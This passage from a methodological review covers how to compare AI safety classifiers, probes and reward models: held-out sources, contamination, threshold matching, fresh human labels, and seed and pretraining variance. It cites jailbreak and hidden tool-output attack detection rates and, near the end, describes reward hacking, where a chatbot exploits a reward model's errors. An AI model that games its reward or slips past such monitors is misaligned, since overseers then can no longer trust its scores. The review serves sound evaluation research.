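Developers usually make a test set by shuffling their labelled prompts and setting some aside. The training and test data then contain prompts from the same sources, so a classifier can score well by recognizing the source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, nearly half of them malicious. The classifiers were linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's hidden state while the model's weights stay fixed. Fomin scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with shuffled data, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing.

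Another simple classifier used features of Llama's hidden state to identify which dataset a prompt came from, with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for these the source reveals the label. The gap also appeared on a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, where the source doesn't reveal the label. Accuracy there was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it didn't. It is less clear that recognizing the source causes the gap, because Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets and the AUC hardly changed.

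The comparison between base models matters more here:

| Base model | AUC, shuffled data | AUC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four base models are within 0.003 of each other on shuffled data but up to 0.091 apart when whole datasets are held out, although the labels are the same. A researcher who used only shuffled data would conclude that the choice of base model hardly matters. The base models differ in size as well as origin. Fully fine-tuned classifiers might differ less, because fine-tuning can change the hidden state, while a probe only reads it.

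Holding out one dataset may not be enough if the training data includes another that closely resembles it. Two of Fomin's datasets consist of direct harmful requests. Accuracy on the pair was 71.1% when Fomin held them out one at a time and 44.6% when the training data contained neither. Researchers should group similar sources and hold out the whole group. Otherwise, the classifiers will look more accurate and more alike than they would on unfamiliar prompts, and the base share may be too small to distinguish from seed noise.

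### Check what the classifiers have already seen

Prompts from a new source can still appear in a classifier's training data, because public datasets borrow from one another. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and that all the duplicates were harmless prompts. Researchers who train their own classifiers can search for such overlaps and remove them, but this is often impossible with released classifiers because developers rarely publish all their training data.

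One alternative is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten released classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, an IBM classifier, fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Qwen3Guard therefore went from 35 points ahead of Granite Guardian to 16 points behind it.

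One explanation is that Qwen3Guard had seen many of the public prompts in training, but Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove this. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, so they are probably harder as well as newer. Nearly all of them are also harmful (135 of 145), compared with 800 of the 1,300 public prompts, so a classifier that seldom flags anything will have lower accuracy on the new set even if its behaviour is the same.

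This seems to explain the result for Llama Guard 3 8B, whose accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. The paper's totals imply that the model caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, so it may not have got worse. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 90% of the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones. That fall is far too large to come from the mix of prompts or from the small sample, which has a margin of error of about 8 points. Reporting results separately for harmful and harmless prompts would avoid this confusion.

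Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took a more controlled approach in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD, has its own training set of 85,164 conversations marked safe or unsafe, from which they excluded seven kinds of failure. These include extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about whether a software tool had worked. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on this set and test it on the excluded failures.

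The restriction makes "off-distribution" a claim that others can check. The team had a language model look for each excluded failure in samples of the training and test conversations. It found the failure in 93% to 100% of the test conversations. In the classifier's training data, it found each of six failures in less than 3% of conversations and the seventh, manipulative advice, in 7.8%. The team attributes most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the checking model. The training and test conversations also overlapped enough in length and reading difficulty that a classifier couldn't easily tell them apart by those features. Nobody outside the companies that built Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard could run these checks on them.

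A classifier built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of only 38.8% across the seven excluded failures, and it caught none of the insecure code. The base model also made more difference on unfamiliar material. A classifier built on Qwen2.5 7B and trained on the same labels caught 87.8% of familiar unsafe conversations, 3 points below the Gemma classifier. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, it caught 26.5% to the Gemma classifier's 46.3%, a gap of 20 points.

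MOOD restricts only the fine-tuning data, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the base models' pretraining data may include some of the excluded failures. This is partly an advantage for studying the base model, because the labels contain almost no direct guidance about these failures. But a base model could do better just because its pretraining text included the test conversations themselves. If the developer has published that text, researchers can search it for the conversations. Otherwise, the best option is to use prompts written after the pretraining data for all the base models was collected.

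If test prompts appear in the fine-tuning data, all the classifiers tend to get them right, which hides differences between base models. If they appear in the pretraining data of only one base model, that model gains an advantage that researchers could mistake for better judgment. This advantage should shrink on newly written prompts of the same kind and difficulty.

### Match the operating points

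Classifiers can disagree simply because their thresholds differ, so Feng and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of the safe conversations of the familiar kind. The Gemma 2 9B classifier detected an average of 33.7% of the excluded failures at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 44.1% at a rate of 2%. Comparing classifiers at their default thresholds could therefore produce a ten-point difference even if they ranked conversations identically.

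Matching classifiers' false positive rates is imprecise. MOOD has 2,160 safe conversations for setting the threshold, so a 1% rate means flagging about 22. In another sample of the same size, the same threshold might flag between about 13 and 31. Comparing classifiers at low false positive rates therefore requires many harmless prompts, and the margins of error should include the uncertainty in the threshold.

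A result from Fomin shows what can go wrong without matching. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in a held-out dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. The Qwen probe may have scored the attacks just below 0.5, in which case a slightly lower threshold would have caught many of them, or it may have scored them no higher than harmless prompts. We can't tell which from the detection rates alone. The result also depends on which layer the probe reads. On the same dataset, a probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught 28.7% when it read a middle layer and 64.8% when it read the last layer.

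Even the instructions given to a judge can move its operating point. Fomin also used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge without fine-tuning and tried four versions of the instructions. The version that detected the fewest hidden attacks (11%) flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts, while the version that detected the most (93%) flagged 18.9%. A judge of this kind that gives only a verdict has no threshold to adjust. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are easier to match because they also provide scores.

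The harmless prompts used for matching also affect the comparison. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probes on Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 0.4% of the ordinary instructions in one held-out set and 17.4% of the company emails in another. Thresholds that match on validation prompts may therefore not match on a new source. A developer who deploys the classifiers will have only the validation thresholds, so comparing the classifiers at those thresholds shows what users would experience. Resetting the thresholds on harmless prompts from the new source shows how much of the disagreement comes from ranking. It seems best to report both comparisons.

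If researchers skip this step, one classifier will often flag nearly everything the other does, and most of their disagreement will disappear once the thresholds match. A threshold difference may partly explain the results of Eiras and colleagues, because three of the four judges flagged fewer harmless responses as well as fewer harmful ones after the change of style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* rules out this explanation for at least one of its judges, JailJudge. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it reliable.

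### Collect fresh human labels

Researchers can count disagreements between classifiers without labels, but they need labels to decide which classifier is wrong. The labels that come with a dataset may not be good enough for this, especially on the difficult prompts where classifiers disagree most. Many of these labels come from language models. In MOOD, for example, one model wrote the responses in the classifier's training set and another scored how harmful they were. If the labelling model belongs to the same family as one of the base models under test, the labels may favour classifiers built on that base model.

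*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) collected new labels for part of WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. Six university students wrote down what the user was trying to achieve in each prompt and judged whether the prompt was harmful, without seeing the original label. The final dataset has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. The students' verdicts matched the original labels in 72.5% of cases. In 15.2% of cases, the students judged a prompt harmful that WildGuardMix marks as safe, and in the remaining 12.3% they judged a prompt safe that it marks as harmful.

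The error rate of WildGuardMix as a whole is probably much lower than 27.5%, because the researchers chose borderline prompts. They trained three small classifiers on a separate part of the dataset and kept prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. But borderline prompts are also the ones whose verdicts are most likely to change with the base model. A researcher who used the original labels to decide between two classifiers that disagreed on these prompts would often count the correct one as wrong.

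The new labels are also open to dispute. Where several students judged the same prompt, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If about half the verdicts were "harmful", two students agreed about 78% of the time, only slightly more often than the students agreed with WildGuardMix. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from prompts on which reasonable people differ. There is some evidence that the new labels are better overall. When Ferrao and colleagues trained otherwise identical classifiers on the two sets of labels, the new labels raised the average score on held-out tests slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811.

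To tell whether classifiers disagree because a prompt is unclear or because they have learned different rules, researchers can have several people label each prompt under the policy that the training labels reflect, without seeing the old labels or the classifiers' verdicts. If the classifiers disagree mainly where the labellers also disagree, the policy probably doesn't settle those prompts, and a clearer policy may help more than a different base model. If the classifiers disagree on prompts where the labellers all agree, that is better evidence that the classifiers have learned different rules.

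Researchers should label the prompts on which the classifiers disagree and a random sample of those on which they all agree. Labeling only the disagreements would be cheaper, but it would miss mistakes the classifiers share, including any that come from a fault common to all the base models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of harmful request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and still mostly wrong by human standards.

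## Measuring how much verdicts change with the fine-tuning seed

Suppose a classifier built on base model A and one built on base model B disagree on 9% of a set of unfamiliar prompts. The base models may be responsible, but two classifiers built on A with different fine-tuning seeds might also disagree on 9%. Before comparing base models, researchers therefore need to repeat the fine-tuning with the same base model and labels, changing only the seed. The disagreement among these repeats is the noise floor, and only disagreement above it is evidence that the base model matters.

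### How to use the noise floor

Researchers fine-tune several classifiers on each base model, changing only the seed, and set every classifier's threshold by the same rule. They then average the disagreement over pairs of classifiers and calculate

excess = D(A, B) − [D(A, A) + D(B, B)] / 2

where D(A, B) is the average for pairs with one classifier built on A and one on B, and D(A, A) and D(B, B) are the averages for pairs that share a base model.

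Suppose a classifier built on A flags a certain prompt with probability p across fine-tuning seeds, and one built on B flags it with probability q. Two classifiers built on A disagree about the prompt with probability 2p(1 − p), two built on B with probability 2q(1 − q), and a mixed pair with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The excess for that prompt is the third probability minus the average of the first two, which simplifies to (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, pairs built on A disagree 18% of the time, pairs built on B 32% and mixed pairs 74%, so the excess is 0.74 − 0.25 = 0.49, or 0.7². Over a whole test set, the excess is the average of these squares, so its true value is zero only if each prompt is equally likely to be flagged with either base model.

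### One base model can lead to different rules

The noise floor has to be measured on the same prompts as the comparison, because it can be low on validation data and high elsewhere. The best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), predates current safety classifiers. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples. All 100 models got between 83.6% and 84.8% of the validation set right, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the items on average.

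The researchers then tested the models on HANS, which contains sentence pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. Some pairs swap the subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The models were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of HANS, so an average over the whole test would have hidden much of the variation.

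Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that McCoy's models form two groups. They blended the weights of two models at a time in varying proportions. When both models had done well on the word-overlap sentences, or both badly, the blends had a low loss on the validation data. When one had done well and the other badly, the loss rose in between, so the two groups occupy separate low-loss regions. On a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, some models near the boundary drifted towards the better region during training. Those deep inside the worse region became more firmly settled there, so longer training does not reliably make up for an unlucky seed.

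Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another to find the layers where the groups differ. Joining models from different groups reduced accuracy only a little in the early layers but a lot in roughly the last quarter of the network. The models therefore seem to share most of their processing, and the seed mainly affects how the last layers use it. This resembles the toy calculation in which the base model represents intent and vocabulary equally strongly and the seed determines which one the classifier uses.

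A researcher who fine-tuned only one classifier per base model could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of the base model. But BERT is much smaller than current safety classifiers, and McCoy's task has nothing to do with harm.

### Toxic-language classifiers

Gomez, Machado and colleagues carried out the closest study of harm classifiers, *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). They fine-tuned ToxDectRoBERTa, an existing toxicity classifier with about 355 million weights, 40 times on 4,601 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset whose toxic texts mostly avoid slurs and swearing. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa base, a pretrained model with about 124 million weights, 20 times on 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw datasets. Only the seed varied within each set of runs. They discarded runs that performed too far below a published classifier of the same kind,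 which left 35 ToxiGen classifiers and 16 Jigsaw classifiers. Test accuracy for the ToxiGen classifiers ranged from 83.4% to 86.8%.

The table shows the average disagreement between pairs of classifiers and the share of texts on which at least two classifiers conflict.

| Test data | ToxiGen classifiers: pairs disagree | ToxiGen classifiers: any conflict | Jigsaw classifiers: pairs disagree | Jigsaw classifiers: any conflict |
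|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 8.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateXplain | 8.4% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

Depending on the set of classifiers, the seed could therefore change the verdict on about a quarter or a third of the texts. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. The comparison is too strong for most of these texts because, by their calculation, the classifiers split 14% to 86% on an average contested text, or about 5 against 30.

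The share with any conflict is the ambiguity of the set, which rises with the number of classifiers, while average pairwise disagreement does not. If a proportion p of all possible seeds lead to a flag, the chance of at least one conflict among n classifiers is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a text that 1% of seeds would flag, the chance that at least two classifiers disagree is 15% with 16 classifiers and 30% with 35, while the expected pairwise disagreement is 2% in both cases. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% may therefore come from the different numbers of classifiers. The pairwise figures of 8.3% and 6.9% are a fairer comparison and the ones to use as noise floors. Pairs of McCoy's 100 models likewise disagreed on 6.9% of validation items, while on at least 28% of the items some models were right and others wrong.

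The seed probably explains few of the mistakes on unfamiliar data. The published ToxiGen classifier that Gomez and colleagues used as a reference got only 58% of DynaHate right. If the retrained classifiers did about as badly, they must have made mostly the same mistakes, because two of them could have disagreed on up to 84% of the texts but disagreed on only 8.4%. Those mistakes could come from the base model, the labels or a different standard of toxicity in DynaHate, and repeating the fine-tuning can't show which.

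Verdicts depended more on the seed for some topics than for others. Among the ToxiGen classifiers, the share of texts with any conflicting verdicts was 35% for texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% for texts attacking women or men. Among the Jigsaw classifiers, the share was more than twice as high for racist texts as for texts attacking women or men. The size of these gaps is uncertain because another passage in the paper gives 38% for racist texts and 20% for texts attacking women or men without naming the classifiers. Gomez and colleagues regard the unequal rates as discrimination, but texts about some groups may also be harder to classify, and the comparison doesn't control for that. Either way, an auditor who suspects that a base model affects verdicts on one topic needs a noise floor for that topic.

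Gomez and colleagues tested whether the seed matters only for texts that people also find unclear, using two datasets that record each annotator's verdict. The classifiers disagreed with each other more often on texts that divided the annotators, but they also disagreed on many texts with unanimous labels. This result probably overstates somewhat how often they disagree on texts that people find clear, because some texts in one dataset had only one annotator, whose verdict would count as unanimous.

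The other dataset, WikiDetox, was part of the Jigsaw training data. Pairs of Jigsaw classifiers disagreed on only 1.3% of its texts, while pairs of ToxiGen classifiers disagreed on 6.3%. A noise floor measured on training texts would therefore probably be too low for new texts.

### A lucky seed is often not a better classifier

Classifiers trained with different seeds can differ in test accuracy even when none of them is better in general. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Average accuracy on 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy between runs would be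 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, compared with about 0.15 on the test set.

The reason is that each run's mistakes were almost independent of one another. About 36.2% of the runs classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Luck of this kind averages out over very many images, but not completely over a few thousand. For classifiers with two possible verdicts and a reasonably large test set, Jordan's estimate of the real differences in quality can be written as

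real variance ≈ observed variance − D / (2n)

where D is the average pairwise disagreement and n is the number of test items. With 2,000 prompts and a D of 8%, the last term alone gives a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Two equally good safety classifiers could thus easily differ by a point in validation accuracy, and choosing the higher-scoring seed would gain little.

This argument is about average accuracy, so single items can still get conflicting verdicts. Jordan's runs were almost equally accurate overall, but 36.2% of them got that first image right and the rest got it wrong. Similarly, a safety classifier can block a person's prompt when fine-tuned with one seed and allow it when fine-tuned with another, even if overall accuracy is almost the same.

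The argument also doesn't extend to shifted data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on the ImageNet photographs and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Fine-tuning can also be unstable on familiar data. Across 1,000 runs on a paraphrase task, the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 points for the larger BERT-Large. The range from 0% to 66.2% in McCoy's experiment is also far too wide to come from independent mistakes, which would mostly have cancelled out. Each model must have got many of the swapped sentences right or wrong together, as would happen if the models had learned different rules.

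### Larger safety classifiers

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because repeatedly fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of compute. The most detailed recent evidence on safety classifiers comes from smaller models. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained models with 400 million weights to label prompts safe or unsafe, using up to 15 seeds for each version. Across seeds, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts) had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 2.0 points.

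Training settings had a large effect on this spread. One set of classifiers used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Its standard deviation fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points after the researchers chose a better learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Test-set noise can't explain most of the 1.99 points. Even if the classifiers had shared no mistakes, the term D / (2n) would give a standard deviation of only about 1 point on the 1,709 test prompts. A poorly chosen learning rate can therefore increase the variation between seeds enough to hide an effect of the base model.

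Alderete and colleagues found no sign that the seed affects classifiers less when they answer with a word, as Llama Guard does, even though these classifiers have no new output layer with random starting weights. With LoRA, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for classifiers that answered with a word and 1.8 for those with a new output layer. When they trained all the weights, the figures were 1.3 and 0.9.

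Some results for classifiers above one billion weights show how overall scores vary with the seed. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B, already a safety classifier, on 480 labelled items with five seeds. The share of unsafe items it caught rose by an average of 6.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The new classifier exceeded the researchers' limit on blocking harmless items with four of the seeds but not the fifth. A developer who trained only one classifier could therefore have reached either conclusion about whether it was fit for use.

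The small number of labels probably contributed to the spread. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports results for safety classifiers that reason before answering. The standard deviation of their overall F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, was 0.016 with 500 training examples and 0.005 with 5,000. Each classifier had a different random sample of examples, so these figures include variation from the training data as well as seed noise.

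No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often individual verdicts change with the seed in a safety classifier with more than one billion weights. The 7% to 8% from Gomez and colleagues is the closest available figure, but it may not apply to other classifiers because disagreement between seeds can vary widely by task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. Pairs of models disagreed on 5% of items when answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, but on 21% when judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

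The fine-tuning seed can also change the behavior of the chatbots that safety judges rate. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on ordinary instructions, with five seeds each, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the answers. Researchers comparing safety judges should therefore give every judge the same stored responses, so that variation between chatbots doesn't add to the variation between judges.

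### How many seeds to use and what to report

One classifier per base model is not enough to compare base models. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which comparisons with one run on each side found a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. Giving both classifiers the same seed doesn't solve the problem, because a seed may affect different base models differently, and repeating a training run with the same seed may not give identical results on modern hardware.

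The right number of seeds depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to find. Alderete and colleagues use a standard approximation for the smallest difference in average accuracy that a comparison would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds on each side. The table applies it to a stable and an unstable training procedure. The last column shows the chance that none of the n classifiers learns a rule that 20% of seeds lead to.

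| Seeds per base model | Detectable difference, s = 0.5 points | Detectable difference, s = 2 points | Chance of missing the rarer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 points | 4.6 points | 51% |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 3.5 points | 33% |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 2.5 points | 11% |
| 15 | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | 4% |

Three seeds are probably enough only for a rough check of average accuracy. Five per base model seem a reasonable minimum for estimating the noise floor, and ten are safer for off-distribution prompts, where classifiers trained with different seeds may learn different rules. Five classifiers form ten pairs, but these are not independent measurements because each classifier appears in four of them. Margins of error should therefore be calculated by resampling whole classifiers as well as prompts.

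A paper should state how many seeds it used, what the seed controlled and why any runs were discarded. Discarded runs matter because, in Gomez and colleagues' results, adding back the four discarded Jigsaw classifiers raised the share of HateXplain texts with any conflict from 26.6% to 31.6%, though pairwise disagreement rose only from 8.5% to 9.0%. Along with the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, researchers should report average pairwise disagreement for each test set and topic, separating harmful from harmless prompts. If they also publish every classifier's score on every prompt, others can recalculate the noise floor at a different threshold. This noise floor covers only fine-tuning, and repeating the pretraining may add more variation.

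## Separating the pretraining run from the fine-tuning seed

Base models from different companies differ in training text, size and design, and also by chance. To isolate the effect of chance, researchers can repeat the pretraining with the same text, size and design. If classifiers built on different runs disagree more than classifiers built on the same run, the extra disagreement comes from chance differences between the pretraining runs, which could not have been predicted from the data or architecture.

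### The nested design

In a nested design, researchers pretrain several base models on the same data and fine-tune each of them several times on the same labels, changing only the seed. Five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning seeds each give 25 classifiers, which form 300 pairs. In 50 of these pairs both classifiers come from the same run, and in the other 250 they come from different runs. Let D_same be the average disagreement of pairs from the same run and D_new the average for pairs from different runs. Then

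base share = (D_new − D_same) / D_new

For example, suppose that classifiers from half of all possible pretraining runs flag a certain prompt with 90% of fine-tuning seeds, and classifiers from the other half flag it with 30% of seeds. Two classifiers from the same run disagree 18% of the time in the first half and 42% in the second, which averages 30%. A classifier from a randomly chosen run has a 60% chance of flagging the prompt, so two classifiers from different runs disagree 48% of the time. The 18-point difference is twice the variance of the flagging chance between runs, and 48 points is twice the total variance of the verdict, so the base share is 18/48, or 37.5%. This version of the base share leaves out differences between prompts, which would otherwise dominate the total.

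The number of pretraining runs limits how precisely anyone can estimate the effect. If the effects of the runs follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, and 0.8 to 1.4 times with 25. Extra fine-tuning seeds make each run's average more precise but can't make up for a shortage of runs.

### Familiar items depend more on the fine-tuning seed

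Zhong and colleagues used the nested design with five sizes of BERT, from 4 to 24 layers. They pretrained ten models of each size and fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks: sentence inference, recognizing duplicate questions, and judging sentiment. The table shows how often two models disagreed on sentence inference test items from the same sources as the training data. The last column gives the result of the formula above.

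| BERT size | Same run, new fine-tuning seed | New pretraining run | Base share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% |
| Small | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% |
| Medium | 8.0% | 10.7% | 25% |
| Base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 15% |

Across the three tasks, the fine-tuning seed caused 2 to 8 times as much variance as the pretraining run, giving base shares of 11% to 33%. The ratio was higher for larger models. This might only reflect their higher accuracy, because a model that always gets an item right has no variance on it. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared items on which the models made similar numbers of errors. The largest BERT still had less pretraining variance than the next-largest.

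For the Base size, the seed variance was 0.043 and the pretraining variance was 0.010. An average over five fine-tunings still contains a fifth of the seed variance, or about 0.009. Without the correction for seed noise, the pretraining variance would have appeared nearly twice as large.

The published split covers only familiar items, and the models answered questions about language, with no harm labels involved. These limits weaken the conclusion an auditor would probably draw from this experiment alone, that the particular pretraining run is a minor concern.

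### MultiBERTs and a bias measure that depends on the run

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT models pretrained on the same text with different starting weights and data orders. They fine-tuned each model five times on a range of tasks. On familiar sentence-inference items, fine-tuned models from the same pretraining run disagreed 6.4% of the time, and those from different runs disagreed 9.9% of the time. On the HANS items that a model gets wrong if it relies on words shared between the two sentences, disagreement rose to 11.7% within a run and 18.1% between runs. Accuracy on these items varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining runs.

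The extra disagreement due to the pretraining run therefore grew from 3.5 to 6.4 points on the unfamiliar items in HANS. But disagreement between fine-tuning seeds grew in proportion, so the pretraining run's share of the variation stayed at 35%.

The pretraining run mattered more for a measure of gender bias. Sellam and colleagues trained a system to identify whom a pronoun refers to, then checked whether its errors and preferences followed the real proportion of women in each of 60 occupations. Accuracy was fairly stable, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the correlation with the occupational statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

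Some of that range comes from training the pronoun system, so the researchers averaged the five systems built on each pretraining run. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages of random groups of five systems drawn regardless of run. Even allowing for rounding, these figures imply that the pretraining run accounted for at least about two thirds of the variance. D'Amour and colleagues' results for similar measures imply a far lower share, 26% to 30%, but those results came from only five runs.

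The high figure is less surprising because Sellam and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, so the fine-tuning seed could not change the hidden state. Five systems per run were also too few to separate the runs cleanly. When the researchers trained 25 systems on each of five runs, the results for four of the runs moved closer together. The fifth still differed, with an average correlation of 0.571 compared with 0.368 for another run (p = 0.009).

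### The Multi-Bootstrap

To calculate margins of error for such results, researchers have to allow for the limited number of pretraining runs as well as the limited number of test items. Sellam and colleagues developed a procedure for this called the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw pretraining runs at random from those available, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
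2. Draw test items in the same way.
3. Calculate the score for the chosen runs on the chosen items, averaging over the fine-tuning seeds within each run.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error.

When two treatments start from the same base models, each repetition uses the same sample of runs for both. Sellam and colleagues used this paired version to test a remedy for gender bias. They trained each of the 25 base models further on text with randomly swapped male and female pronouns, and the average correlation with the occupational statistics fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). A researcher could compare two sets of harm labels the same way, by fine-tuning each base model separately on each set.

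When the treatments use different base models, the procedure resamples the runs separately for each. The researchers pretrained another 25 models entirely on the swapped text and got an average correlation of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models with only some extra training. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Ignoring the small number of occupations would therefore have made a doubtful improvement look well established.

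The procedure's mathematical guarantee requires many runs and many items. With only three or five pretraining runs, the margins of error will probably be too narrow.

### Reward models with nearly equal accuracy

Reward models are closer to safety judges, because both score a language model's responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. For each task, they fine-tuned every base model five times, giving 25 reward models per size. The pretraining runs differed slightly more than those in MultiBERTs, because the seed also determined which sample of the text collection each model was trained on.

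On validation data, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy at predicting which of two summaries people preferred, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For replies from a digital assistant, average accuracy was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Two summary models that are each wrong on about 29% of the validation pairs could still disagree with each other on up to 57% of them.

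The researchers then had the reward models choose among new responses from a different language model. The table shows how often two reward models disagreed when choosing between two responses.

| Task and model size | Same run, new fine-tuning seed | New pretraining run | Base share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million weights | 9.6% | 18.9% | 49% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 11.4% | 22.0% | 48% |
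| Summaries, 3 billion | 14.1% | 21.9% | 36% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 11.5% | 19.5% | 41% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 12.6% | 19.0% | 34% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 14.0% | 18.8% | 26% |

As in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the base share fell as the models grew, mostly because the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement in larger models.

Selecting from more responses made the differences larger. When a 3-billion-weight reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. A randomly chosen summary scored 0.67 in all three cases. A reward model that picks the highest of many scores tends to select responses that it overrates. The higher scores from models of the same run, compared with those from other runs,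 suggest that they share some of these errors.

Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning, which trains a chatbot to produce responses with higher scores. The chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found that agreement between reward models fell as this training went on, especially between those from different pretraining runs.

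### What combining several runs can fix

If reward models from different pretraining runs make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five, again using each to choose the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model then compared each chosen summary with one from the original summarizer. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five models from the same pretraining run, and 90.0% with five models from different runs. When the task was to choose the best of 32 assistant replies, the corresponding rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

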